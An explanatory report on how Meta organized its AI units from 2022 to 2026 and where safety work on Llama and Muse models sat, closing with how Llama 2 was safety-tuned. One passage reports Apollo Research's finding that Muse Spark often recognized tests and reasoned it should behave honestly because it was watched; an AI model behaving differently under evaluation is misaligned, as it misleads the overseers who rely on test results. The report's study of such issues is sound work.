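# Meta's AI reorganizations and the place of Llama safety work: FAIR, GenAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs

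## Meta's AI units, the Llama models and the places where safety work can sit

Meta Platforms, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text how to answer questions, write and produce code. Its best-known family is Llama, which was released in successive versions from February 2023 to April 2025. A newer family, Muse, replaced Llama at the top of Meta's range in April 2026. A research lab called FAIR produced the first Llama, and a product group called GenAI took over the line in 2023. Since June 2025, a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) has held model building, AI products and FAIR itself. Some people at Meta worked on making the models safe throughout this period, but it is harder to establish where they worked in the company and what they could do when they found a problem.

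### A lab, a product group and a division

FAIR began in 2013 as Facebook AI Research, under the computer scientist Yann LeCun, and was later renamed Fundamental AI Research. It worked rather like a university department. Its researchers published their papers and gave away their code, including PyTorch, a software framework that underlies most of today's leading language models. Goldman (2025) points out in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* that FAIR never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humanity's collective intelligence. LeCun publicly doubted that language models would reach even human-level intelligence.

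A product group instead works to put features in front of users, and its head is responsible for whether they arrive. Meta formed one for generative AI (software that produces text, images and the like) on February 27, 2023, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that it would "turbocharge our work in this area", according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023). The group brought together dozens of employees from teams across the company. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that its head, Ahmad Al-Dahle, would report to the chief product officer, Chris Cox. The group inherited the first LLaMA model, which Meta had released the previous Friday.

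Zuckerberg announced MSL on June 30, 2025, after the poor reception of Llama 4, with Alexandr Wang, cofounder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, as Meta's chief AI officer. TBD Lab, a small unit inside MSL, trains the largest models. In March 2026, Meta set up an engineering organization outside MSL. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that the new organization's head, Maher Saba, reports to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth.

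| Unit | Formed | Head at the start | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR | 2013 | Yann LeCun | Inside MSL since June 2025 |
| GenAI | February 2023 | Ahmad Al-Dahle | Chris Cox, chief product officer |
| MSL | June 2025 | Alexandr Wang | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive |
| TBD Lab | Mid-2025 | Alexandr Wang | Inside MSL |
| Products and Applied Research | August 2025 | Nat Friedman | Inside MSL |
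| MSL Infra (computing infrastructure) | August 2025 | Aparna Ramani | Inside MSL |
| Applied AI engineering | March 2026 | Maher Saba | Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer |

Saba's applied AI organization matters for safety because its planned work uses the same techniques that developers use to teach a model what to refuse. In a memo quoted in The News International's *Meta builds applied AI organisation to improve model performance*, he wrote that it would improve existing models through "advances in reinforcement learning and post-training techniques". Some of the work that shapes a model's behaviour may therefore happen outside the division that trains it.

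### How a model comes about, and what "open" means

Training a language model has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, engineers run a huge amount of text through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts each next fragment of text well. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but has no consistent way of using it. Given a question, it may continue with more questions instead of answering it.

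Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Engineers show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The model learns to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, calls post-training the step that gives a model its "personality". Safety tuning is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests.

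A trained model is a file of numbers, and its developer decides who gets the file. Meta has developed both closed models, which people outside the company can use only by sending requests to its servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and train further.

- February 24, 2023: LLaMA, at first for researchers who applied for access.
- July 2023: Llama 2, with downloadable weights.
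- April 2024: Llama 3, with downloadable weights; the larger Llama 3.1 followed in July.
- April 5, 2025: Llama 4, with downloadable weights.
- April 8, 2026: Muse Spark, the first model from MSL, closed. Version 1.1 followed in July, as Fortune (2026) reported, and version 1.3 on September 2, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).
- August 10, 2026: Muse Glimmer, a small model of 30 billion parameters, with downloadable weights.
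- October 12, 2026: Muse Wonder, closed, which Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, describes as the lab's first model that Meta calls frontier-class.
- October 15, 2026: Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, which Meta released for download and announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

(Muse without a second word is something else again, a personal AI agent that Meta launched on September 8, 2026.)

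Meta now keeps its strongest model closed and releases weaker ones openly, so Llama can no longer be described as open and Muse as closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg, reports Wang's explanation that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

Meta can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers if the model proves unsafe, but it can't recall open weights that people have downloaded. In November 2022 it released an online demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and took it down three days later because it produced racist and inaccurate text. With an open-weight model, Meta can publish an improved version, but people can keep the old file and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. Any protection Meta wants in the file therefore has to be there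 on release day. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) relays Meta's statement that Muse Spark Open received extra safety training because others can modify such models.

### Four places for safety work

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed and how to fill a closed room with it. Meta can intervene in four places.

The earliest place for safety work is the model's training. Engineers can remove dangerous material from the pre-training text, but that would achieve little here because many bottles sold in supermarkets carry the warning not to mix the products. Safety tuning works better. A well-tuned model will probably refuse to answer, but it may not if the user presents the question as a scene in a detective novel, and it will not if someone has downloaded the weights and trained the model to stop refusing.

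A filter is a separate program that checks the request before the model receives it, the answer before the user does, or both. It may well catch a request for a dangerous recipe disguised as a detective novel, because the answer still contains the recipe. It is weaker against a user who asks about the chemicals today and about ventilation tomorrow, because neither question looks dangerous on its own. Meta can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on.

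Reviewers who check a product before launch look at a plan and never meet this user. They consider what the assistant will do, whether teenagers will have access to it, which tests it has passed and what the law requires. They might insist that every question about household poisons gets safety advice, or that the company keep a feature away from children. That would protect far more people than one refusal does. But they'll miss phrasing that no tester thought of and any later change that nobody brings back to them.

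The last place where safety work can sit is with whoever approves the release. The approver sees this request, if at all, as part of a percentage. Kahn reports that on one benchmark, Muse Spark refused 98% of requests that might help someone develop a bioweapon. Somebody then has to judge whether the other 2% matters, given the filters and how people will use the model. Meta calls the risk that remains after safeguards "residual risk", and in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* it judged the residual risk of running the model inside its Meta AI assistant "acceptable". The approver cannot teach the model to refuse the question about cleaning products, and can only approve the release, delay it or rule out open weights.

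In its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta attributes the model's refusals to "pretraining data filtering, safety-focused post-training, and system-level guardrails". These guardrails are filters and similar controls. Meta adds that its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, the company's rules for catastrophic risk, sets thresholds that a model must meet before deployment.

The four places also depend on one another. For example, test results can mislead an approver who relies on them if a model behaves better under test than in use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined a near-final version of Muse Spark and found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had observed in any model. The model often identified a scenario as a test and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Meta's own follow-up found initial evidence that this awareness had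 an effect on a small subset of alignment tests, none of which concerned the dangerous capabilities that inform a launch decision.

### What it takes to have a say

A safety team can work at one of these places for years without influencing what the company releases or when. Engineers who improve a model's refusals may learn the launch date only when everyone else does. Three questions help show whether a safety team has a say: can it delay a release, can it change what is released, and does it report to the person who wants the release?

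Delay is the most obvious of these, though it proves little by itself. Meta postponed the model code-named Avocado from a planned date in March 2026, but Williams, citing the New York Times, attributes the delay to weak results in reasoning, coding and writing. The test is whether safety staff can delay a model that everyone else considers ready.

Changing a release can mean anything from another round of tuning to dropping a feature or keeping the weights closed. A team that can change a release but not delay it must fit its changes into the time left on the schedule. That may be plenty of time to add a new filter, but it is unlikely to be enough to fix a problem in the pre-training data.

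The reassuring answer to the reporting-line question is "no". If the head of a safety team works for the executive who has promised a launch in April, that executive settles any dispute about the date. Safety staff anywhere inside GenAI would ultimately have reported to the chief product officer. But people who work among the model builders see problems early and can alter the training itself, whereas an independent reviewer often gets a finished model and a deadline. The closeness that makes a team less independent can therefore help it change a release, so the three answers need to be read together.

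In the Muse Spark launch post, Meta discloses the model's evaluation awareness and then writes, "We concluded this was not a blocking concern for release". Evidently a concern can block a release, but Meta does not say in the post who "we" are, to whom they report, or whether anyone argued for waiting.

### The evidence, and how far to trust it

Meta's own publications are the best source for what Meta promised, what it tested and when it released something. They sometimes include facts that are awkward for the company, such as the Apollo finding. They are much less reliable on whether Meta kept its promises. With Llama 4, for example, Meta published benchmark scores from specialized versions of the model and then released a different version to the public, as Kahn recounts. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little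 bit". In April 2025, a Meta executive had denied a different accusation, that the company trained its models on test sets.

Statements by named people come next, and readers can weigh them by what the speaker saw and stands to gain. LeCun has since left to start his own company and has long been sceptical of language models, though neither fact makes him wrong about the scores. On a podcast in October 2026, Zuckerberg and Wang together described how MSL began. Witman reports their account of a call of about 44 minutes in April 2025 and a long memo from Wang two days later. They were the only two people on the call, and they have the most reason to tell the story favourably.

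Leaked memos such as Saba's are often a better source on reporting lines and stated aims than anything Meta publishes, because they were written for colleagues rather than the public. But a memo records what a manager intended on the day of writing, and newspapers usually print only a few sentences of it. If those sentences don't mention safety, the full memo may still have discussed it.

The weakest evidence is press reporting from unnamed sources, especially when other outlets repeat it. In March 2026, NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive* described Wang as losing influence, with researchers moving to other managers. It drew on the New York Times and Business Insider and added no sources of its own. Seven months later, Wang appeared beside Zuckerberg on the podcast as the trusted head of the lab. Both accounts may have been accurate at the time, or the podcast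 may have been good public relations. The creation of Saba's organization is solid, since a memo supports it, but the claim about Wang's standing comes from people readers cannot identify, and more articles repeating it would not add evidence.

Mint writes that Muse Spark Open met release criteria from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", but in its April 2026 documents Meta calls its rules the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Either Meta has renamed the rules since then or the newspaper got the name wrong, and only a document from Meta can settle which.

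## How Llama moved from FAIR to the GenAI product group, 2023 to May 2025

Llama began in FAIR soon after Meta moved the lab into the division that makes its virtual-reality headsets in June 2022. Over the next three years, Meta gave Llama, the lab's best-known model, to a product group, placed FAIR under the executive who oversaw that group, and finally split the group in two. Meta also moved the staff who worked on potential harms, and explained their transfers in much the same terms as the other changes.

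### FAIR goes to Reality Labs, June 2022

Until 2022, much of Meta's AI work belonged to one central organization under Jerome Pesenti, a vice president. Meta (2022) announced the organization's break-up in a post by Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. Teams working on recommendations, advertising and user protection moved to product engineering. FAIR kept its mission and leaders but joined the research arm of Reality Labs, the headset and augmented reality division that Bosworth also headed. Bosworth credited Pesenti with the plan, and Pesenti left Meta the month of the announcement.

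Bosworth thought the central AI organization was too far from the products. He wrote that it had given Meta "leverage in some areas" but had made it hard to integrate AI as deeply as the company hoped. The product groups would therefore own the AI systems they used. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) reported the same moves and noted that Google and Microsoft also wanted machine learning to spread beyond their research units. A new committee of AI leads under Joelle Pineau, one of FAIR's heads, was to assess progress across the company.

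Some of FAIR's staff seem to have taken the move badly. *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) describes a seeming demotion that prompted many researchers to leave. *Inside Meta's big AI reorg* (Heath) quotes a milder account from Zuckerberg, who said in January 2024 that FAIR had operated "pretty independently" and that he wasn't sure its people would have called themselves part of Reality Labs. These accounts are compatible, because researchers could work independently and still see their place in Reality Labs, Meta's headset division, as a demotion.

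### Two model teams and too few chips

FAIR had two teams building language models in 2022. A mostly American team released OPT-175B, named for its 175 billion parameters. A team in Paris was working on the smaller model that became LLaMA, believing that an efficient model could rival much larger ones.

Training models like these ties up large numbers of specialized chips, and there weren't enough for both teams. The technology news site The Information reported on the dispute in September 2023, and McKay summarizes its findings in *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*. The Paris team felt shortchanged, and the disputes continued even after they reached higher management. Antoine Bordes, who led FAIR in Paris and had burned out working California hours, resigned a week before LLaMA's release in February 2023. Meta then scrapped OPT and put members of both teams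 to work on Llama 2. Slashdot's *Inside Meta's AI Drama* (2023) reproduces the opening of the original report, which cites people with direct knowledge of the matter and describes Llama researchers who had quit "embittered".

The best-documented contest for computing power in Llama's early history was between two research teams at FAIR. It began before the GenAI product group existed.

Pineau, by then FAIR's head, gave The Information the only on-the-record description of how Meta settled such matters. A group of leaders from different parts of the business divided up the computing power roughly once a month, and she acknowledged "some tension" between the Llama team and others. If that is right, FAIR's head could argue for the lab's share of its scarcest resource but could not set it. The Wall Street Journal, which interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees, also found that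 Meta's language-model researchers had struggled to get processing power and engineering help, according to a summary titled *Where Is Meta’s Generative Play?*

Meta lost a large part of the original LLaMA team before it handed the model to a new group. The LLaMA paper had 14 authors, and The Information counted more than half of them as gone by September 2023. The Journal counted six of the 14 as gone, along with eight of the OPT paper's 19 authors, some of whom Meta had laid off. The two newsrooms' LLaMA counts differ because they either counted at different dates or relied on different sources.

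### GenAI takes over the line

Zuckerberg announced GenAI on February 27, 2023, three days after FAIR released LLaMA, whose weights leaked online about a week later. He wrote that the new product group would build "creative and expressive tools" in the short term and "AI personas" that could help people in various ways over the longer term. Its head, Ahmad Al-Dahle, had spent 16 years at Apple before joining Meta in 2020. Researchers doing longer-term work, including academic research that Meta would continue to publish, stayed outside the group.

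Meta reorganized to move faster. Axios observed that Meta had done plenty of research on generative AI but had been more cautious than Microsoft and Google about putting it into products, and that the reorganization was meant to change that. The Journal also reported that caution after earlier controversies was among the things that had held Meta back. Because the group that would soon own Llama was created to speed up this work, a safety specialist who asked for more time would be working against its purpose. Nobody in these accounts says, however, that Meta wanted less safety work.

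The date Llama moved from FAIR to GenAI is hard to establish. The February announcement concerned products, and GenAI could build on the existing LLaMA without taking charge of the next version. Two articles in the same magazine differ on who developed Llama 2, which was released in July 2023. Goldman writes that Pineau and FAIR developed both the original model and Llama 2, and that a team inside GenAI under Manohar Paluri, a vice president, took over only afterwards. *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* (Kahn, 2024) credits Llama 2 to the GenAI team.

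McKay's account suggests how both versions could be partly true. Meta put people from FAIR's two model teams on Llama 2 at about the same time as GenAI was drawing several of its first members from FAIR. Some of the people who started on Llama 2 as FAIR researchers may well have finished it as GenAI employees. This is a guess, but a more plausible one than that either journalist invented a team. Which group ran Llama 2 matters somewhat for safety, because the same group also ran the model's safety tuning, which Meta described at length.

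Paluri's team took over the Llama line after Llama 2, which left FAIR "mostly on the sidelines", in Goldman's words. GenAI led the release of Llama 4 in April 2025 with Al-Dahle in charge.

### One executive for both, January 2024

On January 18, 2024, Zuckerberg announced in an Instagram video that Meta was reorganizing its AI teams. His caption, as reproduced by Android Authority, said Meta was bringing its two research efforts "closer together". Kahn went further and called it a merger, and Goldman later wrote that Meta had consolidated FAIR and GenAI "into a single group".

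The caption was more accurate. Heath obtained an internal note from Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and wrote that Pineau and LeCun would now report to Cox instead of Bosworth. Al-Dahle already reported to Cox. The lab and the product group therefore kept their separate heads but now shared a superior. Fifteen months later, Pineau still described FAIR as a distinct organization within Meta, which would make little sense if a merger had dissolved it.

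Zuckerberg told Heath that the idea came from Bosworth. The three executives had been discussing how to align the two groups' research plans, and Bosworth proposed that Cox take over the coordination so that questions would no longer have to go through two senior people. Cox gave employees more ambitious reasons, writing that the change would produce "a more coherent AI research portfolio and roadmap", with Llama as the main vehicle for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can perform most of the mental tasks a person can). He also promised a simpler development process for new research that would "navigate the legal, policy, and brand landscape consistently in an increasingly scrutinized space". This is the closest the published part of his note comes to discussing safety, but it concerns legal, policy and reputational risks to Meta.

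Pesenti had once dismissed AGI as "technobabble", Kahn recalls, and LeCun thought it was a long way off. Zuckerberg told The Verge that he now spoke of general intelligence partly because the best researchers want to work on ambitious problems. He also announced that Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most sought-after kind, and computing power equal to 600,000 H100s when its other processors were included. The announcement also served as a recruiting pitch after the quarrels of 2022 and 2023.

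Opinions differed on what the move meant for FAIR. Zuckerberg said he didn't think it would feel very different, while a former FAIR leader described the restructuring to Goldman as a "blow". They may have been thinking of different things, since researchers' daily work could stay the same even as FAIR lost its separate reporting line to top management. Disagreements between FAIR and GenAI could previously go up to Bosworth and Cox, two executives of similar standing, but now Cox could settle them alone. This was more efficient, which was the purpose of the change. But if someone at FAIR thought GenAI was releasing a model too early, the first senior executive to hear the complaint would now be the one responsible for GenAI's products.

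Complaints about computing power continued after Meta got more chips. Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees in April 2025, and those who had worked at FAIR told her that the lab got less computing power than the generative AI teams. Unlike the earlier feud, this contest was between FAIR and GenAI. The evidence for it is thinner, because there are no figures, Meta would neither confirm nor deny the claim, and several of the people Goldman quotes had left Meta by 2023 and could not have seen the new arrangement from inside. The claim is still believable, since a company that has made Llama its main route to AGI would be expected to give Llama's builders the most chips.

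### Pineau, Fergus and the split of May 2025

Pineau announced on April 1, 2025, that she would leave at the end of May. She had been at the company for eight years, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). She had led FAIR only since early 2023, according to South China Morning Post's *Meta’s AI research chief to exit, jolting US$65 billion investment drive*. Nothing on the record links her departure to the troubled release of Llama 4 four days after her announcement, though people connected the two. Llama 4 belonged to GenAI, not FAIR, and Pineau said that "the time was simply right for me personally".

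The former employees saw her exit as the end of an era. One described FAIR as "dying a slow death", and others said that Meta had steadily moved resources from exploratory research to products. LeCun, who took charge while Meta looked for a successor, disagreed, writing in an email that it was "more like a new beginning" because GenAI's existence allowed FAIR to return to long-term research on what he called advanced machine intelligence, meaning systems that understand the world, reason and plan. Meta told Goldman that it remained strongly committed to the lab and that close work between FAIR and GenAI improved coordination and sped up decisions.

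Some former insiders did not regret the turn to products. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR and now runs the company Lightning AI, called it a "natural evolution". Erik Meijer, whose team Meta laid off in 2022, said it would be great if FAIR disappeared, because companies that want fundamental research should give universities the money instead.

LeCun's defence is reasonable for FAIR as a research institution, but in making it he concedes the main point about Llama's safety. If GenAI freed FAIR to think about other kinds of AI, then FAIR's researchers, who habitually published their findings, were no longer the ones studying the model Meta shipped.

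Meta's choice of Robert Fergus as successor was consistent with LeCun's account. Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab* reported that Fergus, who had helped LeCun set up FAIR, returned to lead it after five years as a research director at Google's DeepMind. Fergus announced the appointment on LinkedIn and affirmed Meta's long-term commitment to AI.

On May 27, 2025, Cox told staff in a memo that he was dividing generative AI between two teams. Axios, which saw the memo, described the division in *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). An AI products team under Connor Hayes took the Meta AI assistant, AI Studio (Meta's tool for making custom chatbots) and the AI features inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A unit called AGI Foundations, under Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel, took the Llama models and the work on reasoning, voice and multimedia.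 FAIR stayed outside the new structure but lost one multimedia team to AGI Foundations. Axios does not give the reporting lines, but both teams very probably still answered to Cox, since he drew up and announced the structure.

Meta hoped that smaller teams would move faster. Cox wrote that he wanted each organization to have "more ownership while minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". Nobody lost a job in the reorganization, but the researchers who built the original Llama had been leaving for some time. According to Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*, five of the first Llama paper's authors were at Mistral, a French company that gives away competing models and was co-founded by two former Meta researchers.

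The published parts of the memo don't mention safety, but the division affects how safety problems get fixed. If the assistant's team found that Llama gave teenagers bad advice about dieting, it could filter the answers in its own app at once, but it would have to ask AGI Foundations to retrain the model itself. Cox wanted to reduce that kind of dependency. A memo that makes dependencies explicit might still help with such a request, because the team would know whom to ask. There was little time to see whether this worked, because Meta dissolved AGI Foundations about three months later and, according to Capital Brief, put its two leaders under Alexandr Wang.

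### Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI

Meta's safety staff had meanwhile gone through reorganizations of their own. Two teams had similar names and different jobs.

Margaret Stewart, a Meta vice president, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018. It had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists. She said its purpose was to help teams "proactively surface and address potential harms to society in all that we build". Members consulted academics, users and outside privacy specialists about new products and changes to existing ones. The team covered Meta's social media products in general, so language models would have been only one of many subjects.

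In September 2022, Meta disbanded the team whose job was to look for harms in everything it built. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, describes the decision as one of that year's cost cuts. Meta had just announced its first fall in revenue since it went public, its shares had lost more than half their value, and Zuckerberg had warned that teams would shrink. The company told the Journal that it remained committed to the team's objectives and would reassign most of the members, but did not guarantee everyone a job. Half a year later, Meta told Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, that most of the former members were still at the company and now worked directly with product teams. FAIR released LLaMA in February 2023, five months after Meta disbanded the team.

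Responsible AI grew out of Pesenti's central organization in 2019 or, according to The Daily Upside, 2020. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) gives the team the main responsibility for preventing harm from Meta's AI ventures. Meta describes its remit more narrowly, as privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. Meta's description is easier to believe because the team predates chatbots, and a typical worry at the time was that an algorithm might work less well for some groups of people than for others.

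Bosworth's reorganization of June 2022 moved Responsible AI into a team called Social Impact and FAIR into Reality Labs. Meta told Bove that it had also decentralized the unit that year, so that its staff worked more closely with product design groups. The unit's director, Esteban Arcaute, said in March 2023 that responsible AI "continues to be a priority at Meta".

Later that year, Business Insider reported that a restructuring had left "a shell of a team" with "little autonomy" and a great deal of bureaucracy, according to ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*. There were also layoffs, and The Daily Upside, citing Business Insider, writes that the team's headcount had halved by October 2023. One source said the team had stopped concentrating on reducing harm and now worked mainly to keep Meta within the law and out of court.

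The sources are unnamed, at least some of them were probably unhappy, and employees complain of "little autonomy" in most departments. The halved headcount is stronger evidence, since Meta could easily have corrected a wrong number. Nobody in this coverage, friendly or hostile, says that Responsible AI delayed a Llama release or had the power to delay one.

### Four weeks in the autumn of 2023

Before its international AI safety summit in early November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to describe their safety practices. Meta (2023) replied in a document dated October 20. Meta began the section on developing more capable models responsibly by writing that FAIR had "spent the past decade working to develop safer AI systems", and added that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team".

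About four weeks later, The Information reported that Meta was breaking up that team. A Meta spokesperson confirmed it, according to Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team*. Most members went to GenAI, and the rest went to the AI infrastructure group, which builds the systems that Meta's engineers use to develop and run AI.

Meta told Reuters that it made the change to bring the staff "closer to the development of core products and technologies". A spokesperson said the changes would let Meta "better scale to meet our future needs". Jon Carvill, who ran communications for AI at Meta, told The Information that the company would keep investing in responsible AI and that the former members would continue to support "relevant cross-Meta efforts" in the field.

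The October statement may not have been false when Meta sent it. The team existed and had staff, and the employees who drafted the submission to a foreign government may not have known about the reorganization, which was still being prepared. But the team had reportedly lost half its members by that month, so "continue to invest" was a generous description, and it would have misled a reader in London about where Meta's safety work was heading.

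In October Meta said it was investing in a team, but in November its spokesperson said it was investing in "safe and responsible AI development". The second claim is much harder for an outsider to check. An outsider can ask who runs a team, how many people it has and whether it still exists, as reporters did in November. The same submission is also vague about who stress-tested Llama 2. It attributes the work to "various groups of internal employees, contract workers, and external vendors", which could describe almost any arrangement of staff.

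### Closer to the model, or under the product chief

The case for dispersing the responsible AI team was better than the headlines suggested. GenAI was about to train Llama 3, and Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that training had begun. Inside GenAI, a fairness specialist might choose training examples, test unfinished versions and tell engineers directly when the latest one had become worse, whereas a specialist on a separate team could write guidelines without knowing whether anyone would read them. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* quotes Kashyap Kompella, head of the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, who saw "definitely some logic" in putting ethics staff near engineers because each side learns the other's aims and constraints. ITPro, which thought the team "more or less" gutted, also granted that the staff could bring other voices into development.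 If Business Insider's sources were right that the team had lacked autonomy, Meta gave up less independence than the news suggested.

Meta applied the same argument to nearly everything. Bosworth had used it in 2022 for advertising and recommendation systems, which Meta had strong commercial reasons to look after. So the dispersal of the Responsible AI team isn't good evidence that Meta valued safety less than its other work.

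The argument works less well for safety than for advertising. An advertising specialist and a product manager both want the product to make more money, so they can share a boss without conflict. A safety specialist sometimes has to tell the product manager to wait. Kompella recognizes this and recommends both embedding ethics staff with engineers and keeping a separate layer of governance for risk, legal matters and compliance. Bove reports that Microsoft, which laid off its ethics and society team in the same year, kept a central Office of Responsible AI to set company-wide policy. Meta had its company-wide review of new products, but that does not replace specialists who follow a model through its training.

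Other analysts gave TechTarget less flattering explanations. Nikhil Lai of the research firm Forrester attributed the change to Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency". Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested that Meta, expecting new laws in Europe and the United States, might soon care more about complying with them than about advice from its own ethicists. That would fit the account of the source who said the team had already turned to compliance, though it would be odd for Meta to disperse a team doing compliance work if it expected more of it. None of these analysts had inside knowledge, and Meta did not answer TechTarget's questions.

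The reporting lines are stronger evidence than guesses about motives. Most of the moves from 2022 to 2024 went in the same direction.

| Work | Summer 2022 | After January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research (FAIR) | Reality Labs, under Andrew Bosworth | Under Chris Cox |
| Building Llama | FAIR | GenAI, under Chris Cox |
| Responsible AI staff | Social Impact team | Mostly GenAI, under Chris Cox; the rest in AI infrastructure |
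| Responsible Innovation staff | A separate team of about two dozen | Mostly reassigned to product teams |

In the spring of 2024, a GenAI employee who thought Llama 3 needed another month of safety tuning would have gone first to Al-Dahle, whose group was building the model, and then to Cox, whose products were waiting for it. A colleague at FAIR who agreed would have gone to Pineau and then also to Cox. This arrangement resulted from more than one decision, and nobody is on record as having intended it. Meta moved the responsible-AI staff to bring them closer to the engineers, and two months later it moved FAIR to reduce the number of meetings its executives needed.

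## How Llama was tuned for safety, and who did it

When the responsible-AI specialists joined GenAI in late 2023, the product group already had a method for teaching Llama what to refuse. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) had described it that July, including the formula for deciding when to prefer a safe answer to a helpful one. Meta described the tuning of Llama 3 at similar length a year later, but its April 2025 launch post for Llama 4 covered the subject in a few paragraphs.

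### Llama 2: safe answers written by hand

Meta did little to make Llama 2 safe during pre-training. The team left out some websites with a lot of personal information but otherwise didn't filter the text. A classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic. Keeping such documents makes the model easier to turn into a detector of hate speech, and crude filters can remove harmless text about minorities along with the abuse. Touvron and colleagues also observed that models trained on less filtered text needed fewer examples to learn safe behaviour. But this choice left most of the safety work to post-training, and Touvron and colleagues warned that nobody should deploy the pre-trained model without significant safety tuning.

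Safety tuning began with trained annotators writing prompts that might draw an unsafe answer. Each prompt combined a topic (terrorism, eating disorders, medical advice) with a way of asking (role play, a false premise, deliberate misspelling). The annotators then wrote the answer the model should have given, which had to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks and, where possible, offer further information. The team added these examples to the ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good answers.

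After a few thousand examples, the model's own safe answers were more detailed than the average annotator's, so the team stopped asking people to write answers and had them compare the model's answers instead.

### Two scores and a threshold

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a hostile prompt and chose the safer of two answers. In 18% of the safety data, the chosen answer was safe and the other was unsafe. Both answers were safe in 47% of cases and unsafe in 35%. The team left out every case in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

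The comparisons went into training a reward model, which is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and predicts how highly people would rate the answer. Meta trained two of them, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single program may struggle to reward both full answers to ordinary questions and refusals of dangerous ones. For each pair of answers, training reduced this quantity:

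−log σ( *r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) − *m* )

Here *r* is the score the program gives an answer, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *m* is a margin that grows with the strength of the annotator's preference. The quantity shrinks as the chosen answer's score increases relative to the other answer's.

On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with the annotators 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%, a difference too small to give much reason for training two models. The helpfulness comparisons give a stronger reason, because the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model only 56.2%, not far above chance. Both models did better when the difference between answers was clear. When annotators had rated one answer significantly better on safety, the safety model agreed with them 94.3% of the time.

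In the last rounds of training, the team used a form of reinforcement learning that needs a single number for each answer, so it had to combine the two scores. Call the safety score *S* and the helpfulness score *H*, both between 0 and 1. The rule was:

- The reward is *S* if the prompt carries a tag for risky requests, or if *S* is below 0.15.
- In every other case the reward is *H*.

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest in the loft, and the question has no tag. One answer recommends petrol and a match. It is brief, confident and effective, so it might score 0.90 for helpfulness but 0.08 for safety. A second answer recommends a pest controller and might score 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.80 for safety. The first answer's safety score is below the threshold, so its reward is that score, 0.08. The second answer's safety score is above the threshold, so its reward is its helpfulness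 score, 0.70. Training therefore pushes the model towards the second answer.

If the question is tagged, only the safety score counts, so the pest controller answer gets 0.80. A flat refusal to discuss wasps, with a safety score of 0.97 and a helpfulness score of 0.05, would beat it with 0.97. Without the tag, the same refusal would get 0.05. Tagging a harmless prompt can therefore teach the model to refuse it.

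A missing tag, by contrast, could let an unsafe answer keep its whole helpfulness score if its safety score was 0.15 or higher. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers.

The team adjusted the reward in two ways before using it. It first applied the logit function, ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)), which turns a reward of 0.70 into about 0.85 and one of 0.08 into about −2.44, and put the results on a common scale. It then subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's answers diverged from those of the original model. Without a restraint like this, a model can learn to produce answers that earn high rewards even though people rate them poorly.

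### Context distillation and red teaming

The next technique, context distillation, works because a model often behaves better when told to. The team put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a hostile prompt and collected the answer. It then trained the model on the prompt and answer without the instruction, so that the model would behave as if the instruction were still there. Since annotators had labelled the prompts by type of risk, the team could also use more specific instructions. For a request to spread misinformation, for example, the team instructed the model to refute the false claim and then supply evidence.

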